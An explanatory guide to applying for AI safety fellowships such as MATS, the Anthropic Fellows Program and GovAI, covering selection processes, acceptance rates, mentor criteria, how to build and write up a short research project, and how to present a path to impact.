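# Showing evidence of execution in AI safety fellowship applications

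## How fellowships choose and what selectors say they look for

An AI safety fellowship is a usually paid position in which someone fairly new to the field does research under an experienced researcher for some weeks or months. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and the work ranges from experiments on language models to mathematics, computer security and public policy. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), a directory of ways into the field, describes mentored programmes of this kind as "the most common route from outside the field into a research role".

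The best-known fellowships reject more than nine in ten applicants. Programmes commonly say they look for evidence of execution, meaning work that the applicant has finished and others can inspect, such as code, a replication of someone else's experiment, a paper, a policy memo, or an event that took place.

Fellows are supposed to contribute something new to AI safety, whereas introductory courses such as BlueDot Impact's teach what researchers already know and debate. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a large research fellowship in Berkeley and London, treats such a course as a starting point. Its ideal applicant already understands the field about as well as someone who has finished BlueDot's technical or governance course (MATS, 2026). MATS also advises people to think again if they mainly want "a structured curriculum with clear assignments" or a line for their CV.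 Its fellows work out a project with a mentor, the researcher who supervises them, write a research plan partway through and present their results at the end.

### How MATS selects

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes the application process for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Applicants first choose one or more of seven broad research tracks: empirical work, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and a track for founders and people who want to build up the field. The form opened on August 18, 2026 and closed on September 6. According to MATS, most people who applied the previous winter, for the summer 2026 cohort, needed only one to two hours to complete the form. That is too little time to produce much new evidence, so the form is mostly a place to report work already done.

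Applicants who get through then choose streams within their tracks. A stream is a group with a shared research agenda, led by one or more mentors, and MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants can choose as many streams as they like. The next steps vary by stream, and MATS lists interviews, coding assessments, writing samples and work tests, which are tasks that imitate the work of the fellowship. MATS may also contact an applicant's references. It sends them a form with its own questions, so they can't just submit a standard recommendation letter.

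At the end, each stream ranks its applicants and each applicant ranks the streams. MATS uses both sets of rankings to send each applicant at most one offer, even if several streams want them.

This arrangement gives mentors a lot of say, and their criteria differ. The Alignment Research Center, a small group that tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, asks MATS applicants for "a strong math background and mathematical maturity". The mentors of a biosecurity stream care most about whether a fellow will try many approaches to a problem, such as calling experts and companies or building a prototype, and consider a background in engineering or physical science optional. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, relied heavily on a work task in 2024 and held no interviews, according to a comment in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

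There was also a good deal of central filtering before any mentor saw a name in the summer 2026 round. The details come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis on a website separate from the programme's own. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar. Language models then graded the remaining applicants against rubrics, and about 600 went forward to the streams. For the empirical track the score was

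composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

and technical execution was itself half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS then adjusted the research score for relevance. Experience close to the work of the chosen streams counted in full, adjacent experience at 0.85 and distant experience at 0.60.

The adjustment can have a large effect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and two applicants both earn 80 for research skills, one for work directly in the area and the other for work in a distant field. The research score adds 40 points to the first applicant's total and 24 to the second's. That 16-point gap is larger than the most the second applicant could earn for soft skills. The formula had no separate term for degrees or motivation, although a grader could have let either influence the other scores. The weights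 may have changed since, because the analysts meant their work to inform the design of the next round.

### The odds

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, because applications grew faster than places. It had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in 2022, which at a 33% acceptance rate implies about a hundred applicants. For summer 2026 it announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort up to then, and it has since moved to three cohorts a year.

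The best available figure for 2026 comes from the unsigned analysis, which reports 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers, or a little over 5%. This doesn't show that getting in became easier after 2025, because the 4.3% figure counts first-stage applicants while the newer one counts completed applications, and the two groups may not be the same. The analysis is also careless in places, describing the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree as growing when its own table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The application counts are more straightforward and fit the general trend, rising from 1,184 for the summer 2024 cohort to 2,210 for summer 2026, with ups and downs in between.

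Other programmes are about as hard to get into, or harder. cleverhack relays estimated acceptance rates from a May 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum widely read in the field: 3–10% for selective full-time programmes, nearer 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which had more than 2,000 applications. These figures are second-hand and only a rough guide.

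### What the programmes ask for

MATS has very few formal requirements. Applicants must be 18 before the programme starts. MATS welcomes applicants of any nationality and level of experience, and does not require earlier work in AI safety.

MATS describes its ideal applicant as someone who understands the field as well as a BlueDot graduate, strongly wants a career in it, and has experience of technical research, "generally at a postgraduate level", or else experience of policy research or a background that suits AI governance. It encourages people who fall short of this to apply anyway and adds that several past fellows got in without expecting to. Still, anyone who reads only the eligibility rule will misjudge the competition. MATS mentions experience rather than degrees, but most people who have done research at a postgraduate level did it while working for a postgraduate degree.

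Anthropic is the most explicit about favouring execution. In the current call for applicants to its Fellows Program, it writes that it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials", and that applicants don't need a PhD, earlier experience in machine learning or published papers. Fellows spend four months on an empirical project with a mentor from the company. The program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, announced in December 2024, and has since taken more than 200.

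In its job description for cohorts from July 2026 onwards, Anthropic still requires fluent Python. It also looks for a strong technical background in a field such as computer science, mathematics or physics, and for people who "can implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly". It lists experience with machine-learning research and a record of open-source contributions among the things strong candidates may also have. Selection includes a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Applicants could easily misread the page's line about a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, which is part of the company's policies for full-time staff and comes after the fellowship description.

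Governance programmes use similar criteria for different work. GovAI, a research organisation that studies how societies should manage advanced AI, runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* invites applications from anyone interested in a career helping decision-makers through the transition to advanced AI. After School Africa's scholarship listing, *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*, gives the selection criteria as quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and fit with the team, with no strict degree requirement. Selection starts with a written submission and a short automated assessment, followed by a paid work test and an interview.

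GovAI also has an applied track in London for people whose main job will not be research. GovAI welcomes experience in communications, events, operations, fundraising and programme management for this track. A well-run conference may be better evidence than a paper for these applicants.

### Where standing still counts

Selectors still care about a person's past position, and Anthropic's programmes are the clearest example. For the Anthropic Residency, whose latest round closed on November 22, 2026, Anthropic (2026) sought people who had "led ambitious work" in a technical field. It named professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and staff-level engineers (a senior rank in software companies). Applicants needed no background in machine learning. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year and, the company says, reflects seniority.

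Anthropic's reason is that as AI models become more capable, good research depends more on setting a sensible agenda and judging which questions deserve the effort. If that's right, speed at writing code and running experiments will distinguish applicants less than it used to, and a long career in another science may be good evidence of the judgement selectors want. But the Residency still gives weight to execution, because it looks for people who have led ambitious work, which few do without some seniority.

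MATS also has a residency for projects of 6 to 24 months. MATS assesses "the quality and seriousness of your work, not the titles or credentials" on a CV, but when it announced the scheme in August 2026, it said the programme was for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work. The track for people from adjacent fields is not meant for anyone new to research either. Confidential or unpublished work may count, which helps people from industry but does little for beginners.

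At least one fellowship, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, requires a PhD, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience. It is a four-month post for people in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. These programmes mostly accept other proof in place of a degree, though none rejects degrees as such.

### Four kinds of evidence

A selector can have four kinds of evidence about an applicant: credentials, stated interest, finished work and performance on a work test. Credentials are formal markers of ability from an institution, such as a degree, a grant or an employer's name. Stated interest is what applicants write about their motivation or concern, with no action to support it. The programmes don't publish their reasons for trusting these kinds of evidence differently, but much of the difference follows from how much effort each takes to produce, how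 easily an applicant can fake it, and how closely it resembles the fellowship's work.

A statement of interest is weak evidence of commitment, because anyone can write a moving paragraph about catastrophic risk in an evening, and a language model can write one in seconds. MATS bans language models from every part of the application unless a particular test or form allows them, monitors for their use and may disqualify applicants who break the rule. The ban helps ensure that the application reflects the applicant's own writing, but it can't show whether they are sincere. Programmes still ask about motivation, which is sensible because a brilliant test result doesn't show whether the applicant intends to stay in the field.

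A doctorate is close to the opposite case. It costs years, and a university can confirm it. The trouble is resemblance.

Ethan Perez leads a research team at Anthropic, and MATS says fellows on his projects run large numbers of machine-learning experiments to find out which safety techniques work. A doctorate in machine learning may have consisted of similar experiments, so it is more direct evidence that an applicant can run them than a doctorate in medieval history, which is still good evidence of intelligence and persistence. The relevance multiplier in the summer 2026 scoring is a crude estimate of how much an applicant's past work shows about their ability to do the fellowship's work.

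Applicants choose their own projects, so their finished work can resemble the fellowship's work as closely as they like. A project takes weeks or months, and a selector can open the result and look for mistakes. It is harder to see who did the work. A co-author may have had the ideas, a supervisor may have fixed the analysis, and an AI agent may have written most of the code. The possibility of AI-written code has made a tidy repository weaker evidence than it was a few years ago. References help, as does asking the applicant why they ran one experiment and not another, since people who did the work can usually answer.

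A work test reduces the advantage of a well-connected applicant with a famous supervisor, because the selector chooses the task and can give everyone the same one with the same time limit. Applicants can still cheat if they take the test at home. A few hours' work also can't show how someone responds when their original idea fails weeks into a project. MATS lists willingness to revise or abandon a first idea among the traits of fellows who thrive. A two-month project with its wrong turns written up is better evidence of that willingness.

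Work tests take staff time to set and mark, and some programmes also pay for them, so they tend to come after the written application has reduced the number of candidates. An applicant who would do well on a work test but has no finished work to list on the form may never get to take one.

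## Producing a project that shows research ability

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has people apply to his MATS stream by doing a small research project. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an output. Nanda has explained what he rewards in more detail than most mentors, so his task is a useful example of a short project even for people applying elsewhere.

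### Nanda's task

*I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025) sets out the rules for the round that closed in August 2025. Applicants chose an interpretability problem, worked on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and sent in a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary, and as long as they liked on general learning beforehand. Nanda planned to admit about 32 people to a paid five-week online phase ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. He would then choose about 8 of them, largely based on their sprint projects, for a 12-week research phase in Berkeley.

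*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced a deadline of December 23, 2025 for the following round and again offered about 32 places online and 8 in person. The odds of continuing past the online phase used to be better. In an early round, according to MATS, nine of the 19 people who finished that phase continued.

Applicants who miss the second cut can still benefit from the online phase. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who got no further found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped another 8 to 10 write papers from their sprint projects. A former Nanda fellow now at Anthropic also plans to interview sprint participants Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

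Nanda's ideal application is "one that teaches me something new". He wants applicants to form a hypothesis about a model, gather evidence for and against it, and explain what they found. He values clear writing, technical skill, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making sensible decisions during the project. By this standard, an applicant whose hypothesis is false can still do well if the evidence against it is convincing.

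The choice of problem also depends on Nanda's current interests, which have changed. He has become pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering a model and prefers to study its broad behaviour or use interpretability for practical ends. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, the current description of his stream, even includes methods that don't examine the model's internals, such as reading its written reasoning and changing parts of that reasoning to see what happens. Someone who took a topic from his papers of a few years ago could do careful work on a question he no longer cares much about. He accepts good research on other topics but is more excited by work that matches his interests.

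Applicants may submit interpretability work they have already done, but Nanda holds it to a higher standard, probably for fairness. An older project may have taken six months and had a supervisor's help, so it should be better than something a newcomer did over a weekend. A new project also shows how much the applicant can do in a known amount of time.

Five of the eight people in Nanda's summer 2025 research phase had little earlier experience of interpretability. That is encouraging for newcomers to the subfield, though the five may have had research experience in other fields. The 33 people in Nanda's four most recent cohorts at the time included nine doctoral students or recent graduates in machine learning, who were the largest group, as well as seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. Without the same breakdown for the people he rejected, these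 figures can't show how much a research background helped.

### Perez on speed

Ethan Perez of Anthropic puts much more weight on speed. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* gives rough weights for what makes a strong collaborator on his kind of work, which excludes interpretability:

- 70% for getting ideas to work quickly, made up of 45% for speed of implementation and 25% for the ability to make things work
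- 20% for driving the direction of the project
- 5% for communicating clearly
- 5% for other things, such as being a good teammate

Perez's example of excellent speed is a collaborator who discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next day whether it worked. Working this fast depends a good deal on choosing quick experiments. To get a model to do something, Perez starts by sending it 10 to 100 messages in a chat window. If that isn't enough, he adds examples to the prompt, then generates many answers and keeps the best. After that he tries fine-tuning, or further training on examples. He generally leaves reinforcement learning until last because it is slow and needs complicated code. He also keeps most experiments under about 16 hours, so he can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and spend the day preparing the next.

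Perez tells new mentees to post an update after every full day of work, covering what they did, what they will do next and what is holding them up. He also wants them to bring plots and a ranked list of next steps to meetings. Applicants working alone could keep the same kind of log. It would help them notice dead ends sooner and give them an accurate record of their decisions when they write up the project.

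Perez's advice is about doing research, so the 70% is not a share of anyone's application score. He wrote the weights as targets for people who work with him, and says he only recently met some of them himself, after five years in research. He thinks most people can get good at these skills with 6 to 18 months of practice.

According to MATS's *Aligning Language Models*, an older description of his stream, Perez looked for people who would enjoy spending 95% of their time on coding and experiments. He considered only applicants who were at least 25% likely to want to keep working with him full-time after the programme. Applicants answered 12 short questions, including roughly how many hours they had programmed in each language they knew, and then took a coding challenge of up to 90 minutes. Applicants to the joint stream in which Perez now mentors should be "someone who can run a lot of experiments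 quickly", according to MATS's *Anthropic*. Neither description specifies how much weight finished projects carry.

The two mentors differ partly because Perez usually supplies the project, at least for beginners, so he mainly needs someone who can carry it out. Nanda's applicants pick their own, and he can see from the result whether they chose well. Conmy also values speed because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. If other mentors feel the same, a beginner who has completed several experiments on a modest question is a better prospect than one with a brilliant question and no results.

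### Choosing a type of project

Replicating a published experiment is the easiest place to start, because the paper provides both a question and an answer to check against. SPAR, a part-time research programme, pairs newcomers with mentors. Its *Advice for applying* calls replications "a solid start" for technical applicants and also suggests ARENA, a course of coding exercises in AI safety. A good replication shows that the applicant can get an experiment to run and read a paper closely, though it shows little about how well they choose problems.

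A failed replication is hard to interpret because the original result may be wrong or the new code may have a bug. The applicant can narrow this down by first reproducing one number from the paper with the same model and data. It makes sense only after that to change something, such as the model, and see whether the result still holds.

That change is already a small extension of the paper. Extensions suit people who can run experiments but don't yet trust their own judgement about what to study, and Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) recommends them for this reason. He advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days and followed by at least an hour working out what went wrong. Most of these projects don't need to be public. They let newcomers make beginner's mistakes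 before starting the project that goes on the application.

An extension can be too obvious, though. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, by an applicant who got into an OpenAI stream for autumn 2026, advises against proposing a follow-up that the paper itself suggests, because it shows no original thought. The advice is about research proposals in application essays, and it comes from one person, who was rejected by eight of nine streams. But it fits Nanda's wish to learn something new. Suppose a paper finds that a model gives in when users insist on a wrong answer, and suggests testing larger models. An applicant could instead test a possible explanation of the result by checking whether the model still gives in when the user admits to guessing.

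Choosing a new question gives the applicant the best chance to show research taste, but it also carries the highest risk of finishing with no result. Nanda warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to recognise bad ones. He tells beginners to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to consider another problem after two or three dead ends. With only 12 hours, an applicant needs a question that a first experiment can start to answer on the first day.

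Software engineers may make better use of their strengths by building or repairing a tool. MATS lists open-source projects, along with publications and blog posts, as ways to show that an applicant can produce meaningful results. If the maintainers of a widely used library accept a fix, someone with no stake in the application has checked the work. A new tool that nobody uses lacks that check, so it helps to include a small experiment that the tool made possible. Research mentors will also want some evidence that the applicant can test a hypothesis, which even a popular tool does little to show.

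Policy applicants need written work to show. SPAR suggests that they write a class paper on an AI policy topic or start a blog, and MATS looks for strong writing, familiarity with how government works and enough technical knowledge to engage with AI systems. A policy memo can show all of these in a few pages if it addresses a real decision, such as whether a particular agency should make AI companies report security breaches. A general appeal for governments to take AI risk seriously gives an official nothing to act on. For the memo on security breaches, the applicant would have to establish the agency's legal powers, what companies already report, what the rule would cost and why the obvious alternative is worse. A selector can check each of these points, much as they would check code.

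An applicant choosing between similarly good projects should favor the one that best fits the mentor's needs. SPAR warns that mentors often want very specific skills, such as economics or experience with fine-tuning, and that brilliant applicants without those skills may be passed over. Work from another field can still help. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* calls relevant work in AI safety or biosecurity the most useful evidence of ability, but accepts that strong work of a similar kind elsewhere can also be informative.

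### Help with time and money

People who struggle to finish projects alone can join a structured course. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is free and takes 25 hours. Participants extend a paper or improve research code, then publish a write-up. They meet online for an hour each week with about eight peers and an AI safety expert, who can help when their approach isn't working. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a library for examining the insides of language models. BlueDot gives priority to graduates of its technical course and expects applicants to be comfortable with coding, although people who aren't can do a written project.

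A first project needn't cost much. In its guidance on small grants for sprint participants, BlueDot expected most participants to need $50 to $100 for initial experiments, then up to $500 once they had promising results. It suggested using a free online processor while waiting for a grant decision.

BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* now offers up to $20,000 for computing, living costs, events or travel. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about five days. It has made 1,362 of these grants totaling $4.3 million, an average of just over $3,000 each. Applicants from its community are more likely to get one, and it can't send money to some countries, including India and China.

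### A worked example

A fictional applicant wants to know whether a language model's internal activity reveals when its answers are false. The applicant trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from that activity whether an answer is true. Probes are a reasonable choice for a short project. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that they are a "really boring technique" that works.

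The probe is right on 168 of 200 test questions, or 84%. For a baseline, the applicant trains an equally simple classifier that uses only the text of each question and answer. The baseline is right on 162 of a separate set of 200 questions, or 81%. The probe seems to be more accurate by 3 points.

But another set of questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates how much the difference between the two would typically vary from one set of questions to the next:

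standard error = √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 200) ≈ 0.038

The standard error is 3.8 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the probe and the baseline. A 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 4 points in the baseline's favour to 10 points in the probe's. The project hasn't shown that the probe is better. It also hasn't shown that the two are equally good, because a probe with a real advantage of several points could easily have produced these results.

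A weak write-up might report the result like this:

> Our probe detects false answers with 84% accuracy and outperforms the baseline. This proves that language models know when they are lying and offers a scalable way to catch deceptive AI.

The 84% is accurate, but the reader doesn't learn how well the baseline did or how many questions there were. The write-up also treats false answers as lies, although a model can give a false answer simply because it lacks the right information. A stronger version would be less exciting and more useful:

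> The probe classified 168 of 200 answers correctly (84%). A classifier given only the text classified 162 of a separate 200 answers correctly (81%). The difference is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8, so this experiment does not show that the probe is better. The text alone may contain most of the information that the probe uses. Testing both classifiers on the same questions would give a fairer comparison.

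The last suggestion is a good use of any remaining hours. Suppose the applicant runs both classifiers on the same 200 questions and they disagree on 22, with the probe right on 14 of those and the baseline on 8. The difference is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to about 2.3 points because an unusually hard set of questions now affects both classifiers. The difference is still too small to favour the probe with confidence.

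More questions would help too. With separate test sets, the applicant would need about 1,230 questions for each classifier for a 3-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Perez considers 1,000 examples fairly safe for many experiments, but that would be slightly too few here.

Nanda might well find the second write-up more interesting and more honest. It raises the possibility that false answers are easy to spot from their wording, which would matter to anyone else using the same questions to test a probe.

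### Common failures

The probe project would have looked like a clear success without its baseline, and omitting a baseline can easily ruin otherwise competent work. An accuracy of 84% is poor if 90% of the answers are true, because always guessing "true" would score 90%. Following Nanda's advice to "start by doing the obvious thing" helps an applicant find out in the second hour, rather than from a reviewer, if a simple method does as well as the complicated one.

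Many projects fail because they never reach a conclusion. An applicant who spends all 12 hours on experiments will have to rush the explanation, which Nanda warns against. It is better to run two experiments and explain them properly than to add a third. A full paper is a risky goal for a first project with a deadline. Perez estimates that writing one takes two to four weeks or more, partly because the writing reveals missing experiments.

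Inflated claims often come from applicants writing about what they care about rather than what they measured. For example, an applicant might test one small model on trivia questions and then write about deception in advanced AI. A selector who knows the field will notice, and may then doubt the parts of the write-up that are harder to check. Applicants can avoid this by naming the model, the data and the number of trials in the same sentence as the result, and by keeping any speculation about larger systems separate.

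A selector who tries to run the code may find that it depends on a file that exists only on the applicant's laptop or on a library that has since changed. The repository should list the exact library versions, include the data or a script that downloads it, and provide one command that reproduces the main result. Applicants can test this by asking a friend to run the project on a different computer without help.

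## Presenting past work and a path to impact

Selectors can only give credit for work they understand, and many also want to know where it is leading. A path to impact is the specific steps an applicant expects to take from the programme to work that reduces risks from AI. Much of the public advice on explaining one comes from BlueDot, which in 2024 published two reviews of applications it had rejected. The figures in those reviews cover past applications to its introductory courses, and fellowships may reject people for quite different reasons.

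### BlueDot's rejected applications

BlueDot Impact published the governance figures first. The alignment figures followed in BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications*.

| Main problem | Governance course, April 2024 | Alignment course, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague path to impact | 37% | 54% |
| Misunderstood the course | 32% | 35% |
| Overly complex path | 17% | under 1% |
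| Contradictory goals | 6% | under 1% |

Only about a tenth of the rejected alignment applications fell into groups that mainly concerned missing skills or achievements. But a language model sorted the applications after BlueDot had made its decisions, with staff checking random samples, and each application went into only one group. An applicant with a vague plan and no relevant skills would therefore be counted under only one of those problems. BlueDot also didn't report how many of the people it accepted had vague plans, so the figures can't show how much vagueness hurt an applicant's chances.

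A vague path to impact may lead reviewers to underrate good applicants. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, looked back at participants whom BlueDot came to regard as strong. BlueDot had rated a fifth of them "neutral" when they applied, and Jones thought this vagueness was the main problem with those applications.

BlueDot Impact illustrates the other mistakes with invented examples. In its example of an overly complex path, a computer science student plans a degree in environmental policy, some years in investment banking, a start-up selling developer tools, and only then an organisation that audits AI models. In its example of contradictory goals, a student is about to start an AI policy job at the European Commission after their degree, but also intends to found a police forensics company straight after the same degree. BlueDot objects to two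 definite plans that can't both happen, though it doesn't mind applicants hesitating between two careers.

Applicants can also misunderstand the course in subtler ways. A bank's lawyer who wants to comply with the EU's AI Act would be a poor fit for the governance course, while a lawyer at Ireland's data protection regulator would be a good fit. Both need to know the law, but the regulator's lawyer will help decide how it applies to companies such as OpenAI.

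BlueDot Impact's later review of about 1,000 applications to its technical course again lists misunderstanding the course as a problem, and adds a lack of technical readiness and too little evidence of commitment, this time without percentages. BlueDot considers watching videos and reading LessWrong a start, but prefers applicants who have written an explainer, led a technical discussion or trained a simple neural network, "even if the code is messy". To show commitment, it suggests organising a reading group or setting aside real time for a career change. Fellowships ask for similar evidence on a larger scale.

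### Writing up a past action

An account of past work should cover the problem, the applicant's own part, the result and what the work implies for the next step, with a link so that the selector can check it. The fictional applicant who compared a probe with a text classifier could write:

> I wanted to know whether a probe detects a language model's false answers better than a classifier that sees only the text. I chose the question and wrote the code. A friend suggested testing both on the same 200 questions. The probe scored 84% and the text classifier 81%, which is too small a gap to favour the probe. The code and write-up are at [link]. Next I would like to write questions whose false answers sound as natural as the true ones, and see whether the probe still works.

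Crediting the friend takes very little away from the applicant and makes their claim to the rest of the work more believable. In a team project, the applicant can use "we" for the result and "I" for their own share. In the last sentence, the applicant turns an inconclusive result into a research idea, which a mentor may well ask about later.

The same structure works for events. Someone applying to GovAI's applied track might replace "experienced event organiser" with an explanation that they organised a policy workshop, lost the venue four days beforehand, found another and still had 48 of the 60 registered guests turn up.

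BlueDot Impact prefers one achievement described in detail to a list of small ones. It also warns against details that only an insider could interpret, such as a module code or a paper in an obscure journal identified only by its initials. Vague claims are also hard to judge, since doing "well" in a debating competition could mean winning a national final or scoring a few points at a school club. SPAR wants applicants to replace "ML experience" with the tools and models they have used and the projects they have worked on, and to name the papers that shaped their interests.

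Long lists of courses and programmes probably add little. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, part of the unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, suggests asking applicants what they built, published or contributed instead of having them tick off activities.

### Rewriting a vague answer

Suppose a governance fellowship asks applicants why they want to join and what they will do afterwards. A fictional applicant's first draft might be:

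> AI is going to change everything, and I am passionate about making sure it goes well. I have a strong background in policy and have followed AI safety closely for two years. The fellowship would deepen my knowledge, introduce me to leading experts and help me become a leader in AI governance.

Thousands of people could send this without changing a word. A better draft from the same person might be:

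> I handle breach reports at an energy regulator. Last spring I wrote a six-page memo on whether the UK should make AI companies report stolen model weights, the files that make up a trained model. An official pointed out an existing duty that I had missed, so I corrected the memo and published it at [link]. In the fellowship I want to work out what a report must contain for officials to warn other companies within a day, before the thieves try again. I would then apply for policy jobs at the AI Security Institute or in the government's cyber security teams. I am not sure whether a legal duty would work better than a voluntary scheme, and this project should help me decide.

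The new draft drops the opening about AI changing everything, because every applicant believes something like it. It discusses one risk, the theft of a model, and explains how faster reporting could reduce it. It also replaces "a strong background in policy" with a specific job, handling breach reports for energy companies, so a selector can see how that experience might help with AI companies.

The memo replaces the claim that the applicant has followed AI safety closely for two years. It is a small piece of work, but the selector can read it. The official's correction shows that the applicant sought criticism from someone who knew the subject and acted on it, though it might look like something to hide.

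The revision replaces "deepen my knowledge" with a question that three months of work could plausibly answer. It also replaces the ambition to be a leader with two kinds of job, so the selector can judge whether the goal is realistic. In the last sentence, the applicant admits a doubt. BlueDot Impact accepts uncertainty as long as applicants explain what they are considering and how the programme would help them choose.

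The better draft is more than twice as long, but it would still be short for MATS, where applicants write two answers of about 200 to 600 words each on the first form.

### Why applicants need both

Selectors can't tell from a good project what the applicant will do with the skill. Someone who planned to spend the next decade improving advertisements could have run the same probe experiment. MATS, a non-profit whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, looks for people committed to that aim, "not just a general career in AI". From MATS's point of view, a place is mostly wasted on someone who leaves the field straight afterwards, however good their code. Credentials don't show what an applicant will do either, and BlueDot Impact has rejected plenty of people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications.

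A convincing path to impact with no past work behind it is as easy to write as a statement of interest, and the selector can't tell from it whether the applicant could do the jobs it mentions.

A plan is most believable when the applicant has already started on it. In one of BlueDot Impact's invented examples, an actuary who wants to move into AI governance spends an afternoon building a spreadsheet that estimates how much AI will add to cybersecurity risk over ten years. Even if the estimate is poor, the actuary has tried the work, enjoyed it, and given the selector a reason to believe the rest of the plan.

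### Choosing mentors

An applicant's evidence is worth more to some mentors than to others. The applicant who wrote the memo on stolen models would do better with a mentor who works on security rules than with a more famous one who studies AI and employment. At Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London that accepts about 3% of applicants, a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than overall background, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026).

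Famous names also attract many applicants. SPAR's most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, and its least popular drew five. SPAR labels projects that have few applications, but the label can quickly attract more applicants.

SPAR also recommends applying to many projects. In the same round, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The gain from each extra application is smaller than it looks. If the first group averaged 1.5 applications, the last group averaged eight, and each application succeeded or failed independently, the chance per application would be about 9% in the first group and 5% in the last. Perhaps people who sent many applications spent less time on each, or also applied to projects that suited them less.

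Long forms make this trade-off worse. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes an applicant who applied to nine MATS streams and wrote about 4,500 words in answer to 14 questions, which took 20 to 25 hours over roughly a week. About 1,000 of those words were for a stream whose work didn't excite the applicant much. The applicant now recommends three to five streams, preferably ones where several mentors read the same answers. That seems sensible for MATS, but Pivotal's mentor questions take only 15 to 30 minutes each, which leaves time to apply to more mentors.

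Another applicant interviewed with 12 mentors for the summer 2024 MATS cohort and received offers from five, which the applicant later learned was unusual. Of the items on the applicant's CV, the mentors seemed most interested in a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models and work at METR on measuring what models can do unaided. They asked little about software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. Written answers mattered less than the applicant had expected. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them, and one offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had skipped.

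The 2026 applicant had no machine-learning experience to list and thought an essay was the main reason for the interview with OpenAI. Each of these is a single case, and MATS changed its process between them. Still, they are consistent with each other if mentors rely more on essays when the CV contains little relevant work.

### References

The most useful referee is someone who watched the applicant do the work. A former manager can describe what happened when an experiment failed, which a famous professor who met the applicant twice cannot do. The blogger yeedrag, who applied to seven programmes and received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, named two referees of this kind. One had managed yeedrag's internship testing AI systems for weaknesses at an insurance company, and the other had supervised a first-year university project that became a conference paper.

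A well-known co-author or referee may also help. The 2026 MATS applicant suspects that having a well-known co-author on a mathematics paper strengthened their application. The best referee would be someone well known who also saw the applicant do the work, but few newcomers have such a referee.

People who have worked alone need to find someone who has seen their work and can vouch for it before they apply. A SPAR mentor can do this, and an open-source maintainer who reviewed several of their contributions may be willing to answer questions about them.

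Programmes contact referees at different points. MATS collects two names at the start but contacts them only if it is seriously considering the applicant, and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* checks references in the final round. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship required reference letters for its 2026 round, so referees needed more notice. In every case, it helps to send referees a link to the work, a few lines on who did what, and an explanation of the programme, which they may not know.

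### Interviews

Interviewers may ask about anything in the application, including parts the applicant has forgotten. In an interview for Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, a Google DeepMind researcher gave yeedrag a short coding problem and then asked about a research proposal that yeedrag hadn't thought about in a while. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* recounts how its author prepared carefully to present a paper OpenAI had sent the day before, but struggled when the interviewer asked about the author's own essay. Both applicants got offers anyway, but rereading everything they had submitted would have been an easy way to prepare.

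The applicant with 12 interviews found that mentors most often wanted research ideas on a question they planned to study, and then pressed for detail. Most of these interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Both this applicant and the 2026 applicant regretted spending so much time on the details of mentors' past papers, which the 2026 applicant's interviewer never mentioned.

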